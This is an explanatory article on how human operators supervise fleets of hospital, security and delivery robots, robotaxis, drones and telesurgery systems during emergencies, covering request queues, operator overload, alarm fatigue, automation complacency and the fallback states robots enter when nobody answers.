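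Stopped robots can also block hospital corridors, as stopped cars block streets. Corridors are narrower than streets, and a delivery robot waiting in a doorway can hold up a bed, a fire crew and every robot behind it. But a nurse can push many delivery robots aside in seconds, which nobody can do with a car.

Robotaxi requests are also unusually simple, and many can be answered with a yes, a no or a suggested path. A guard might need ten minutes to deal with an alarm from a patrol robot, so Waymo's 43 vehicles per person is a poor guide for security companies.

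The biggest difference is that a taxi company can stop taking passengers. Waymo lost some fares when it suspended its service, but most of its customers could wait or find another way home. A hospital may need its robots to carry more blood and medicine after a disaster than usual, and a security company's customers pay for drones mainly so they will fly on the night of a power cut. Operators of these fleets have to keep the most useful robots running while they clear the queue of requests for help.

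### Answering the urgent requests first

The simplest remedy is to answer urgent requests first, rather than in order of arrival. When requests have tripled in the sixty-robot example, 16 robots are waiting, but one of the four operators becomes free every 30 seconds on average. A single urgent request moved to the front therefore waits about 30 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In the worst case in the table, it waits about a minute instead of 36 minutes. The other robots wait only slightly longer if few requests are urgent.

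Ranking requests does not give the operators more time, so it fails if most requests get the top rank. It also depends on each robot or its software recognising what is urgent, and a patrol robot that has found someone on the floor may report only an obstacle. A hospital could reduce this risk by having an operator look at every new request for a few seconds before ranking it, but with 60 requests this check alone takes several minutes.

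The ranking should also depend on what a robot is blocking. A robot carrying towels has an unimportant task, but it should come first if it is standing in a doorway that a stretcher has to pass through. Software that ranks each robot only by its own task would put it last. To avoid this, the system needs a map of all the robots and the routes people are using.

If new urgent requests keep arriving, an operator may never reach the lowest-ranked one, and that robot's situation may have got worse since it sent the request. To reduce this risk, a system can raise a request's rank as it waits, or have the robot report again when something changes.

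### One answer for many robots

If 15 robots stop because the same fire door has closed, an operator shouldn't have to answer 15 times. The software can group requests that have the same cause and location and show them as one. If the 60 requests after the alarm come from only six closed doors and lifts, four operators could deal with all of them in about 4 minutes instead of 30.

Waymo's update after the blackout goes further by sending information about the power cut to the whole fleet before the cars request help. Engineers can also reduce the most common requests by improving the cars. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After it improved the cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share fell to about 6%. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is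 unclear how much work this saved.

Sending one answer to many robots also spreads any mistake in it. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote employee gave it incorrect information. If the same answer had gone to 50 cars, they could all have made that mistake. An operator who lets all robots take a detour through a ward may not know that nurses have started bringing patients that way. A sensible compromise is to send the answer to one robot first and to the others only if that robot gets through, with each robot still checking its own surroundings.

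### Reserve staff and a smaller fleet

Extra operators help most when the fleet is only slightly over its limit. When requests triple in the model, adding two operators to the original four reduces the average wait from 8 minutes to about 1 and raises the number of working robots from 40 to 52.

The reserve has to be available quickly, however. In the first example, four operators clear the burst of requests after the fire alarm in half an hour, so colleagues who take 30 minutes to drive in arrive too late to help. Operators at another site could join within a minute or two if they have the right access and know the building. Mary "Missy" Cummings, whose research on fan-out appears above, told Reuters after the blackout that the government should make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A single company's backup may not be enough, because an earthquake could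 affect every city the company serves in a region.

A company can also run fewer robots. In the worst case in the table, four operators keep only about 20 of the 60 robots working, and on average more than 30 are waiting in the queue. If the company parked 30 robots, almost as many would be working as before, and the average wait would fall from 36 minutes to between 6 and 7.

When requests triple but take no longer than usual, taking 20 robots out of service cuts the wait from 8 minutes to about 80 seconds but leaves about 34 working instead of 40. This is probably worth it if the remaining robots have urgent jobs. The company should park robots with routine tasks first, and do it early, while they can still reach a parking place without help, because requests for help with parking would lengthen the queue.

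In its reply to Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If necessary, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. It did not say what level of workload triggers these steps. The 80% example suggests acting when operators are busy perhaps three-quarters of the time, because waits are already long by the time operators are always busy.

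### Sharing the robots or dividing them

A company with several operators can give each of them a fixed group of robots or let all of them serve the whole fleet. In the model, sharing the fleet makes waits much shorter at moderate load. When requests rise by 80%, a robot in a shared fleet waits 70 seconds on average. If each operator has a fixed group of 15 robots, the wait is almost 4 minutes, because one operator may have five requests while another has none. When requests triple, sharing makes little difference. The average wait is about 9 minutes with fixed groups and 8 with a shared fleet, because hardly any operator has time to help another.

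People do not behave exactly like the operators in the model. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, compared the two arrangements in an experiment with 48 people working in pairs. Each pair supervised 24 simulated robots that explored a disaster site on their own, while the two people watched the video for victims and marked them on a map. Half of the pairs split the robots, 12 to each person, and the other half shared all 24. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions.

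Sharing the robots did not significantly change how many victims the pairs found or missed, or how many errors they made. But people who shared reported a lower workload, and the more heavily loaded member of each pair benefited most. They also talked more, for about three minutes per session compared with less than one, and those who talked more tended to make fewer errors. The researchers think partners were correcting each other's mistakes, which is plausible but not proven by the correlation.

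Gao and colleagues then built a queueing model in which, as in the one above, a source of requests sends nothing new while one is outstanding. The model reproduced the experiment's results fairly well. In further simulations, sharing helped most when one half of the robots found many more victims than the other. When the work was spread evenly, dividing the robots between the two operators could work better, especially if one member of a sharing pair slacked off and left requests to the other.

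Emergencies rarely spread the work evenly. A fire on one floor affects the robots on that floor first, and an operator responsible for all of them would be overwhelmed while a colleague had little to do. This is a reason for operators to share robots in a crisis, but they must then avoid taking the same one, which is harder with four or more people than with two. Some pairs in the experiment found a good compromise by agreeing on who would normally watch which robots but still helping each other when necessary.

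### Telling operators when to move on

An operator who spends too long on one robot makes the others wait. Gao and colleagues tested whether an alert could prevent this. One session had no alert. In another, a beep and a message after 30 seconds on one robot suggested switching to a different one, because earlier research had found that the chance of spotting a target declines after about that long. In the third, the system also switched the operator to a randomly chosen robot 5 seconds after the alert.

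The alerts did not change the number of victims that people found. Among pairs with divided robots, they did affect the average time from a victim's appearance on camera to the mark on the map:

| Alert | Average time to mark a victim |
|---|---|
| None | 103 seconds |
| Suggestion to switch | 88 seconds |
| Forced switch | 129 seconds |

The researchers suggest that forced switches interrupted people's work and made them spend time understanding the new robot's situation. Times varied widely between pairs, so the exact differences are uncertain. The forced switch was also a harsh test, since the new robot was chosen at random and might have had nothing to show. Switching people to a robot that urgently needed help might have worked better. Among pairs who shared the robots, the alerts had no significant effect on these times, probably because a free partner could already deal with a waiting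 victim.

Newer algorithms choose more carefully which robot gets help. Fleet-DAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues described in 2022, gives every robot a priority score based on signs such as a broken safety limit, uncertainty about what to do next or a high risk of failure. It then assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. The robots also learn from each correction, so they should need less help later. In tests, mainly with 100 simulated robots, the way people were assigned had a large effect on how much the fleet achieved per intervention.

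This is promising for routine work such as sorting packages, where a robot encounters similar situations thousands of times. The scores are least reliable in a fire, when operators most need them, because the robots have rarely encountered smoke and crowds. A robot may make a mistake with high confidence, which gives it a low score, so nobody checks it. A control room using such an algorithm should therefore let operators override the ranking and reserve some of their time for robots that have not requested help.

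## How overloaded operators make mistakes

In the queueing model, an operator may answer late but never answers wrongly. Real operators in a crisis also take over robots before understanding their situation, watch one screen while something happens on another, and approve proposals without reading them. Quiet hours before the crisis can make some of these mistakes more likely, so extra staff and a smaller fleet do not prevent all of them.

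### Taking over without understanding

An operator who takes over a robot has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) describes a team at a rescue robotics competition whose operator did not know that the robot's camera was pointing off centre. The robot had more collisions as a result, and the team wasted over half of its running time.

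Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how automation contributes to this problem. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that recommended choices or made them itself. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. They had generally noticed the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information more passively when a machine makes the decisions.

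Steering also takes time to recover. In a driving simulator, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that people who took back control from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A remote operator might need longer because, unlike a driver, they can't see the surroundings directly.

Asking people whether they are ready is a weak safeguard. In a Macquarie University experiment, drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

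One remedy is to leave part of the task with the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared two ways of automating an attack on a target. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release, pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task than when the computer did everything. But each decision left to the operator takes time, so a control room with 60 robots can do this only for the few decisions that matter most.

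### What experience changes

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Participants could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

The 11 novices stepped in earliest, and their help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. The five experts and 11 people with moderate experience gave the robot more time to free itself, and their help increased the area it covered. Experts also pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while less experienced people sometimes sent it into a narrow tunnel where it had trouble. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without human help.

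Novices did not seem to realise how little they had contributed. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the middle group rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered, so these averages are rough.

The results matter for a company that plans to call in extra staff during a crisis, because the queueing model assumes that the extra staff are as good as the original four operators. Confident novices might shorten the queue without getting more robots moving.

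The study had few experts, and its analysis seems to treat each person's four attempts as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Participants also had only one robot to watch, whereas an expert with 15 robots may have no time to wait and see whether one frees itself.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to request help instead of relying on them to notice a problem. This would suit a busy control room, as long as the robot can detect when it needs help.

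### The hardest cases and the least practice

Automation takes away much of the experience that operators gain by operating. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to a person. The operator therefore gets the cases the designers could not solve, without the easy ones that used to provide practice.

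Bainbridge gives the example of changing a plant from one setting to another. An experienced operator does it smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators have to take over manually mainly when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

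Operators also gradually lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A guard who receives a request from a robot in a burning building has no such time to prepare.

The same thing can happen as robots improve. Suppose 90 out of every 100 requests take 1 minute and the other 10 take 10 minutes. If engineers eliminate the 90 easy requests, the number of requests falls by 90%, but the total work falls only from 190 minutes to 100. The average request now takes 10 minutes instead of 1.9, and the operator has had less practice. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of requests would cut far too many operators.

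Bainbridge suggests having operators control the system by hand for a short time each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A guard, for example, could drive a patrol robot for 15 minutes on a quiet night. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument and contains little data on how fast skills fade, but its warning about the next generation of operators applies well to robots. The first people to supervise an automated fleet have often driven the machines themselves, while later recruits may never have. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, which is a problem for a company that bought robots to save on staff.

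### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared different degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it did more of a given function or also took over later ones, such as choosing an action after analysing the information. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Correlation with more automation |
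|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to improve performance in routine work and worsen it after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The correlations measure how consistent the direction of the effects was, not their size, so a hospital can't use them to predict how much slower its guards would become.

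The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Among experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured this, so the figure is less reliable than its size suggests. It still gives some support to having the patrol robot detect smoke and the guard decide how to respond.

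Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results applied to complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full control room simulator. Situation awareness increased with more automation, and performance during failures did not get worse.

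Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure should have been in the software that guided the crews through their procedures, not in a valve in the simulated plant. The awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that automation had left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces is still an open question.

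The objection about the valve is persuasive, and a similar distinction applies to robots. In a fire, a patrol robot that still navigates correctly may help the guard the way the software helped the nuclear crews. If smoke interferes with the robot's sensors, the automation has failed, and the earlier experiments are the better guide to how the guard will perform. A large fire could easily produce both situations on different floors.

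NASA slides suggest that transparency, or displaying what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm from failures. Onnasch and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared displays across their experiments, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

### Watching one robot while others fail

An operator can also lose awareness by concentrating too hard. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues (2012) had 13 people supervise a ground robot searching for a target. While they were trying to identify the target, the robot's battery ran low and it automatically started driving back to base. Nine of the 13 kept working on the target and did not understand why the robot was leaving, although the screen displayed the battery warning.

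The researchers then briefly replaced the video that held people's attention with a short explanation. This helped people stop focusing on the target and accept the robot's return. But in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, forcing people to switch to a random robot seemed to slow them down. An interruption is probably more useful if it shows the operator what is wrong and where.

Operators may also overlook a robot because it is doing nothing. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 12 untrained people who watched eight minutes of video from two robots. Participants turned to a robot more often than expected when it was handling objects, and less often when it was driving or standing still. One said that a stuck robot was boring to watch until it seemed to discover something new. A stationary robot may be the one that most needs help, so a control room should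 highlight it on the screen.

Attune is a tool for finding out what draws each operator's attention. It shows operators replays of some of their shifts of gaze, prompts them to explain each one, and uses AI to summarise the patterns as an "attention profile". Designers could then change the robots' behaviour to suit the operator, for example by making one robot less distracting while another does something risky.

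It is too early to do this with confidence. People who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention, scoring 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 12 participants, the score was only 0.24. But the participants had watched different videos and had to talk aloud while watching, so the differences may not reflect lasting habits. Some also doubted their own explanations, and one could not tell whether the replay had brought back a memory or created a false one.

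### Missing rare events after a quiet hour

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it moved twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This is too strong, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught roughly three-quarters of the double steps. But they had about 24 an hour to catch, whereas a guard may wait weeks for an intruder.

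People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people got used to answering "no" and gave up the search too early.

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse at it. A control room with enough guards could rotate them between watching screens and other work. Wolfe and colleagues later reduced misses by showing people short bursts of images with many targets and telling them how they had done. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

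A security company could insert recorded intruders into its video in the same way, provided the tests stop as soon as a real emergency begins. Faking robot faults would be riskier. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a machine that seems to fail more often.

### Ignoring alarms because most are false

People are poor at watching for rare events, so Bainbridge says that alarms have to do it. But even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose sixty patrol robots make 6,000 checks in a night, and three of them involve an intruder. If the software detects all three and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, the guards get about 60 false alarms and three real ones, so roughly 95% of the alarms are false.

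Alarms have overloaded hospital staff for years. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them to be false.

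Frequent false alarms seem to slow people down. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) analysed 210 hours of video from a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift could explain part of the delay, but the result held when the researchers compared each nurse's responses only with that same nurse's other responses.

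The best remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs to act on. Boston Medical Center changed the limits on the heart monitors in one unit so that the remaining audible alarms required a response. Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) report that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, with no sign of harm to patients. This before-and-after comparison covered a single unit, and only a much larger trial could show that no rare emergency goes unnoticed.

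Security companies could review their alarms in the same way, but they would need to record the outcome of each one. A guard may mark an alarm as false without looking at the video, and if engineers adjust the software to match these records, it may stop reporting real intruders.

### Approving without checking

Requests for approval reduce attention in much the same way, because the right answer is nearly always yes. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) measured it in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it alternated between high and low.

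The complacency appeared only when people had several tasks. When watching the engine display was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures. A company that tests its approval procedure with a guard who has nothing else to do may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

AI might make the problem worse. Macnamara (2026) points out that the research that first identified excessive reliance on machines mostly involved simple, rule-based automation. She argues that people may be especially likely to favour information from AI because it adapts to new situations and can resemble an expert. If so, guards could accept a modern robot's fluent explanation more readily than the older experiments suggest.

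Suppose robots make 1,000 proposals, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. An operator with 5 seconds for each proposal accepts almost everything and catches only 10% of the wrong ones, or five. The other 45 go ahead, so the error rate falls only to 4.5%. If the operator also mistakenly rejects just 1% of the 950 good proposals, the review blocks about ten useful actions to stop five harmful ones.

Taking 50 seconds over each proposal might let the operator catch 80% of the errors, but nobody in a crisis has that much time. Software could instead select the 100 riskiest proposals for a careful check and let the others go ahead:

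| Arrangement | Operator's time | Wrong proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | 50 |
| 5 seconds for every proposal | 83 minutes | 45 |
| 50 seconds for every proposal | Almost 14 hours | 10 |
| 50 seconds for the 100 riskiest | 83 minutes | 26 |

The last row assumes that 30 of the 50 wrong proposals are among the 100 that the software selects. If the selection were no better than chance, it would include only five of them, and 46 wrong proposals would go ahead. Selective checking therefore depends on how well the robots recognise doubtful decisions. It also treats all errors as equally serious, so a company might still require approval for every use of force, even if the robot is confident.

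These catch rates are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own. It could insert proposals it knows to be wrong, prevent the robots from carrying them out, and count how many the operators reject. The operators' approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well they catch mistakes, because they should approve 95% of proposals if 95% are good.

Giving people some of the work back can also reduce complacency. In a later experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned the engine task to participants for 10 minutes, and the participants noticed more of the software's failures afterwards. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in which the division of work changed with conditions. Changing the division reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety. A control room should probably return work to operators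 during quiet hours, because doing so during a crisis would lengthen the queue.

### Detecting low awareness from eye movements

If software could detect when an operator had lost track of the situation, it could send the next request to someone else. Eye tracking is an obvious way to try this because it doesn't interrupt the work. Attune records where people look, but it does not measure whether they understand what is happening.

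Nicolas Régis and colleagues (2014) tried to detect when people fixate on a single task, using eye movements and other bodily signals from 23 people in a robot experiment. They trained their software on data from 18 people and reported that it also worked on four others. Four people are too few to tell how often it would fail in a control room with dozens of operators.

Feng Zhou, Jessie Yang and Joost de Winter (2021) had people watch simulated traffic and used software to predict their situation awareness, or how well they had understood the traffic, from their eye movements and their answers to questions. The correlation between predicted and measured awareness was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation between scores. That is accurate enough to study groups, but a prediction about one guard at one moment could be far off.

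People can also look directly at something without noticing it. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. Twenty did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Software that relied only on gaze direction would have recorded that those 12 saw the gorilla.

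No published study appears to have tested such software with operators supervising a working fleet of security or medical robots. Field tests of robot fleets do not always record eye movements, and the OFFSET commanders' headset had no eye tracker. Lighting, glasses and several screens would make measurement harder than in a laboratory.

Even fairly accurate software could add to the alarm problem. Suppose operators have lost track in 50 out of 1,000 checks, and the software is right 90% of the time, both when they have lost track and when they haven't. It would then give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Interrupting a busy operator for every warning would do more harm than good. Using the warnings without interrupting the operator would be safer, for example by sending them fewer new requests for a few minutes.

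## What a robot does when nobody answers

More staff, better ranking and fewer false alarms all reduce the number of unanswered requests, but a large enough emergency will still leave some robots waiting. Designers therefore need to plan the steps a robot takes when a request goes unanswered, ending in a fallback state it can reach without help.

### From the first request to the fallback state

In the hospital fire, suppose a patrol robot reaches a stairwell door that normally stands open and finds it shut. The sequence might go as follows:

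1. The robot moves clear of the doorway, sends a request for help and starts a timer.
2. After 20 seconds without an answer, it repeats the request and adds anything that has changed, such as people gathering behind it.
3. After 40 seconds, the software passes the request to someone else, perhaps an operator at another site, the shift supervisor or a nurse on the same floor.
4. After 90 seconds, the robot enters its fallback state and reports its position.
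5. When somebody is free, they check the robot and return it to work.

The right time limit depends on how long the robot can safely stay where it is. That may be a few seconds on an escape route or several minutes in a wide, empty corridor. A limit based on how quickly operators usually answer works badly in a crisis. In the queueing model for sixty robots and four operators, a 90-second timer would run out for about 3% of requests on an ordinary night. When requests triple, the average wait is 8 minutes and nearly every timer runs out. Most robots that need help would then enter the fallback state, which engineers may have treated as a rare exception.

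Repeated requests can lengthen the queue. If 16 waiting robots each repeat their request every 20 seconds, the operators get 48 messages a minute. A repeat should therefore update the original request and keep its place in the queue.

Late answers are also dangerous. If the guard approves a detour two minutes after the robot has backed into an alcove, the route no longer starts where the robot is standing, and conditions along it may have changed. The request for approval should expire when the robot enters its fallback state, and the guard's screen should show that it has expired.

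### A lost connection or a busy operator

When a robot gets no answer, an automatic receipt from the control room's computer can help it distinguish a busy operator from a failed connection. If the receipt arrives, the operator is probably busy; if not, the connection has probably failed.

When the operator is busy, the robot can still receive a command sent to the whole fleet, and extra staff can shorten the wait. Extra staff don't help when the connection fails, so the company needs a second network and the robot needs instructions stored on board. Returning to where it last had a signal may also help. Operators can't see or stop a disconnected robot, so they have to know in advance what it will do in order to warn people nearby.

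In his comments on the San Francisco blackout, Smith raises a third possibility, that the remote staff answered but the cars' own software rejected every suggestion. Neither more staff nor a better network would solve this. The operator would need to see why the robot had rejected the suggestions, and might then have to send someone to move it.

### Six fallbacks compared

Stopping means halting on the spot. Holding position means using power to stay there, as a hovering drone does. Withdrawing means moving a short distance to a place where the robot is less in the way. Every fallback can be safe in one emergency and harmful in another:

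| Fallback | An emergency in which it is safe | An emergency in which it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Smoke blinds a delivery robot in a wide corridor, and people walk around it | A patrol robot stops in an exit during an evacuation |
| Hold position | A surgical arm keeps tissue out of the way until a surgeon takes over | A surgical arm freezes with a blood vessel open |
| Withdraw | A delivery robot backs out of a doorway to let a stretcher through | An evacuation robot backs away while a wounded soldier is climbing in |
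| Return to base | A police drone with a full battery flies home after a search | A drone flies back to a dock on the roof of a burning building |
| Finish the current step | A surgical robot finishes closing a clip on an artery | A disinfection robot keeps its ultraviolet lamp on while evacuees enter the room |
| Continue under orders given in advance | An evacuation robot drives on to an agreed meeting point after jamming cuts its link | A guide robot keeps leading people to an exit that the fire has reached |

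Makers often design robots to stop when no operator answers, because a stationary robot can't run into anyone. But stopping protects people only from the robot's movement, not from fire or blood loss.

Driverless cars have the same problem. When a car cannot finish a trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call its minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that this concept needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, which relies on a person as a backup, instead of level 4, which does not. A hospital could apply the same test to a supplier's claim that its robots "stop safely" by asking where they stop.

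A better design changes the fallback as the robot moves. At a doorway, the robot would move out of the way before stopping, and in an empty storeroom it would stop where it is. The operator's screen could show each robot's current fallback. Changing the fallback by place and task takes more testing, because ten kinds of place and five kinds of task already make 50 combinations. Letting the robot continue its task needs the most care, because nobody can correct it if conditions change while the connection is dead.

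### Drones that lose their link

A drone uses power to hover, so it eventually has to land. When they lose contact with the pilot, many drones first hover in case the connection returns, then climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off and land. Some let the pilot choose beforehand whether they return, hover or land on the spot.

A drone has to stop hovering while it still has enough battery to fly home. A drone 3 kilometres from its dock, flying at 10 metres a second, needs 5 minutes to get home in still air. Against a headwind of 5 metres a second it needs 10, so even a short hover may leave it without enough power. It also has to fly back high enough to clear every building on the way.

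European rules set the result a drone must achieve after losing its link, but let the maker choose the manoeuvre. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* requires untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover drones of up to 25 kilograms, to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people in the air or on the ground. Drones under 250 grams don't have to meet this requirement, but their makers must still describe what the drone does when it loses its link.

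A separate EASA document on control links says that the crew should be warned while the link is weakening, so they can act before losing it, and that the flight manual should describe the strategy for a lost link. An early warning is very useful to someone flying one drone, but a pilot flying four may get four warnings at once when a mobile network fails, and can probably act on only one or two in time.

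European regulators distinguish a lost link from a loss of control. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describe a loss of control as a situation whose outcome depends largely on luck, that the planned procedures could not handle, or that puts people in grave and imminent danger of death. By this definition, a drone that loses its link and flies home as planned is still under control. The definition comes from an older edition of the risk assessment for more demanding flights, which EASA updated in its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

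In the United States, the proposed Part 108 would require operators to report lost communication and unplanned landings, according to the FAA's fact sheet. These reports could show how often the fallbacks work if the FAA publishes them with the number of hours flown.

### Delay and disconnection in telesurgery

In telesurgery, a surgeon uses a robot to operate on a patient in another building or city. The surgeon's commands take time to reach the robot and the video takes time to come back, so the surgeon sees each movement slightly late.

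Recent trials report short delays. Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, describe five operations between two sites in São Paulo. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 kidney and prostate patients in China to telesurgery or ordinary robotic surgery. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* covers operations between Asia and the Middle East. The last column below shows how far an instrument moving at 2 centimetres a second would travel during the delay:

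| Trial | Distance | Delay | Movement during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifon and colleagues | About 5 km | About 12 ms | 0.2 mm |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 to 2,800 km | 20.1 to 47.5 ms on average, depending on the route | 0.4 to 1 mm |
| *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* | 28,000 km there and back | 164 ms on average | 3.3 mm |

Processing and displaying the video can add more delay. A surgeon can compensate by moving more slowly, but 3 millimetres matter near an artery. In Brazil, the recommended limit on delay is 200 milliseconds, according to *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*. The team planned to switch to local control above that limit, but the delay stayed well below it in both operations, so they never tested the switch.

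Those two operations are probably among the five that Artifon and colleagues describe, since they took place between the same hospitals. Yet Artifon and colleagues say that switching depended on the remote surgeon's judgement, not on a fixed number. They also read the delay from the console only once per operation. A surgeon's judgement can take the stage of the operation into account, but continuous measurement would reveal a worsening connection sooner.

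Cables caused more trouble in these studies than long-distance networks did. In São Paulo, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose near the end of a prostate operation, and the remote surgeon lost control of the robot although the network was still working. The surgeon beside the patient took over and finished the last 10 minutes without complications. In another operation there, backup power kept the robot running through a brief power cut.

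*Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports a similar problem during liver surgery over a distance of 1,200 kilometres in China. A disconnected network cable interrupted one operation for about 3 minutes. The patient had no complications, but a patient bleeding at 200 millilitres a minute would lose 600 millilitres in that time, more than a tenth of an average adult's blood.

Wang and colleagues gave the robot a dedicated line with a backup and connected the surgical teams over a separate 5G link, so the teams could probably still talk to each other if the control line failed. A local surgeon could take over at a second console in the operating room, but nobody had to in any of the 32 telesurgeries. As with the eight gallbladder operations, there were too few cases to rule out a fairly high failure rate, here up to about 9%. The trial's only failure was in the group having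 ordinary robotic surgery, when equipment crushed a cable before the patient had an anaesthetic.

Having a local surgeon ready is common practice. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* describes this arrangement with a local console. Artifon and colleagues say that international guidelines require a standby surgeon and a standard handover procedure.

Relying on a standby surgeon conflicts with one of the main hopes for telesurgery, which is to treat patients in the disaster zones and places without specialists that Wang and colleagues mention. A hospital that can provide a standby surgeon needs remote help less. For some operations, a general surgeon who can stop bleeding and close the wound may be enough. Where there is no surgeon at all, the team would have to accept that a disconnection could leave nobody able to finish the operation.

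### When the whole fleet falls back at once

A fallback that is safe for one robot may be unsafe when many robots use it at once. Suppose 15 robots on a hospital floor lose contact with their operators and all head for the same nearby alcove, which has room for three. The other 12 end up in the corridor outside, where they block each other and anyone pushing a bed.

Drones may fill the landing sites. If eight return at once to a single landing pad and each occupies it for 90 seconds, the last one hovers for more than 10 minutes and may run out of power before its turn. Ground robots drain their batteries more slowly, but one that waits for hours with its radio and sensors on may have no power left when somebody wants to move it.

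Makers of security and hospital robots do not seem to have published a tested fallback for an entire fleet, but several designs look practical. In one, each robot would always have a reserved parking place that it could reach without help, and would keep that reservation until it had another. A floor with ten places could then hold only ten robots, but the system would work during a network failure because each robot would have already stored its reservation.

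The parking places must also be positioned so that parked robots don't block others. In 2015, Michal Čáp and colleagues described "well-formed" layouts, in which a robot standing at any parking or work point never cuts off the others' routes between such points. A planner can then find routes for new tasks even if some robots stay parked. The layout does not help if a robot breaks down in a corridor, so the hospital still needs people who can move it.

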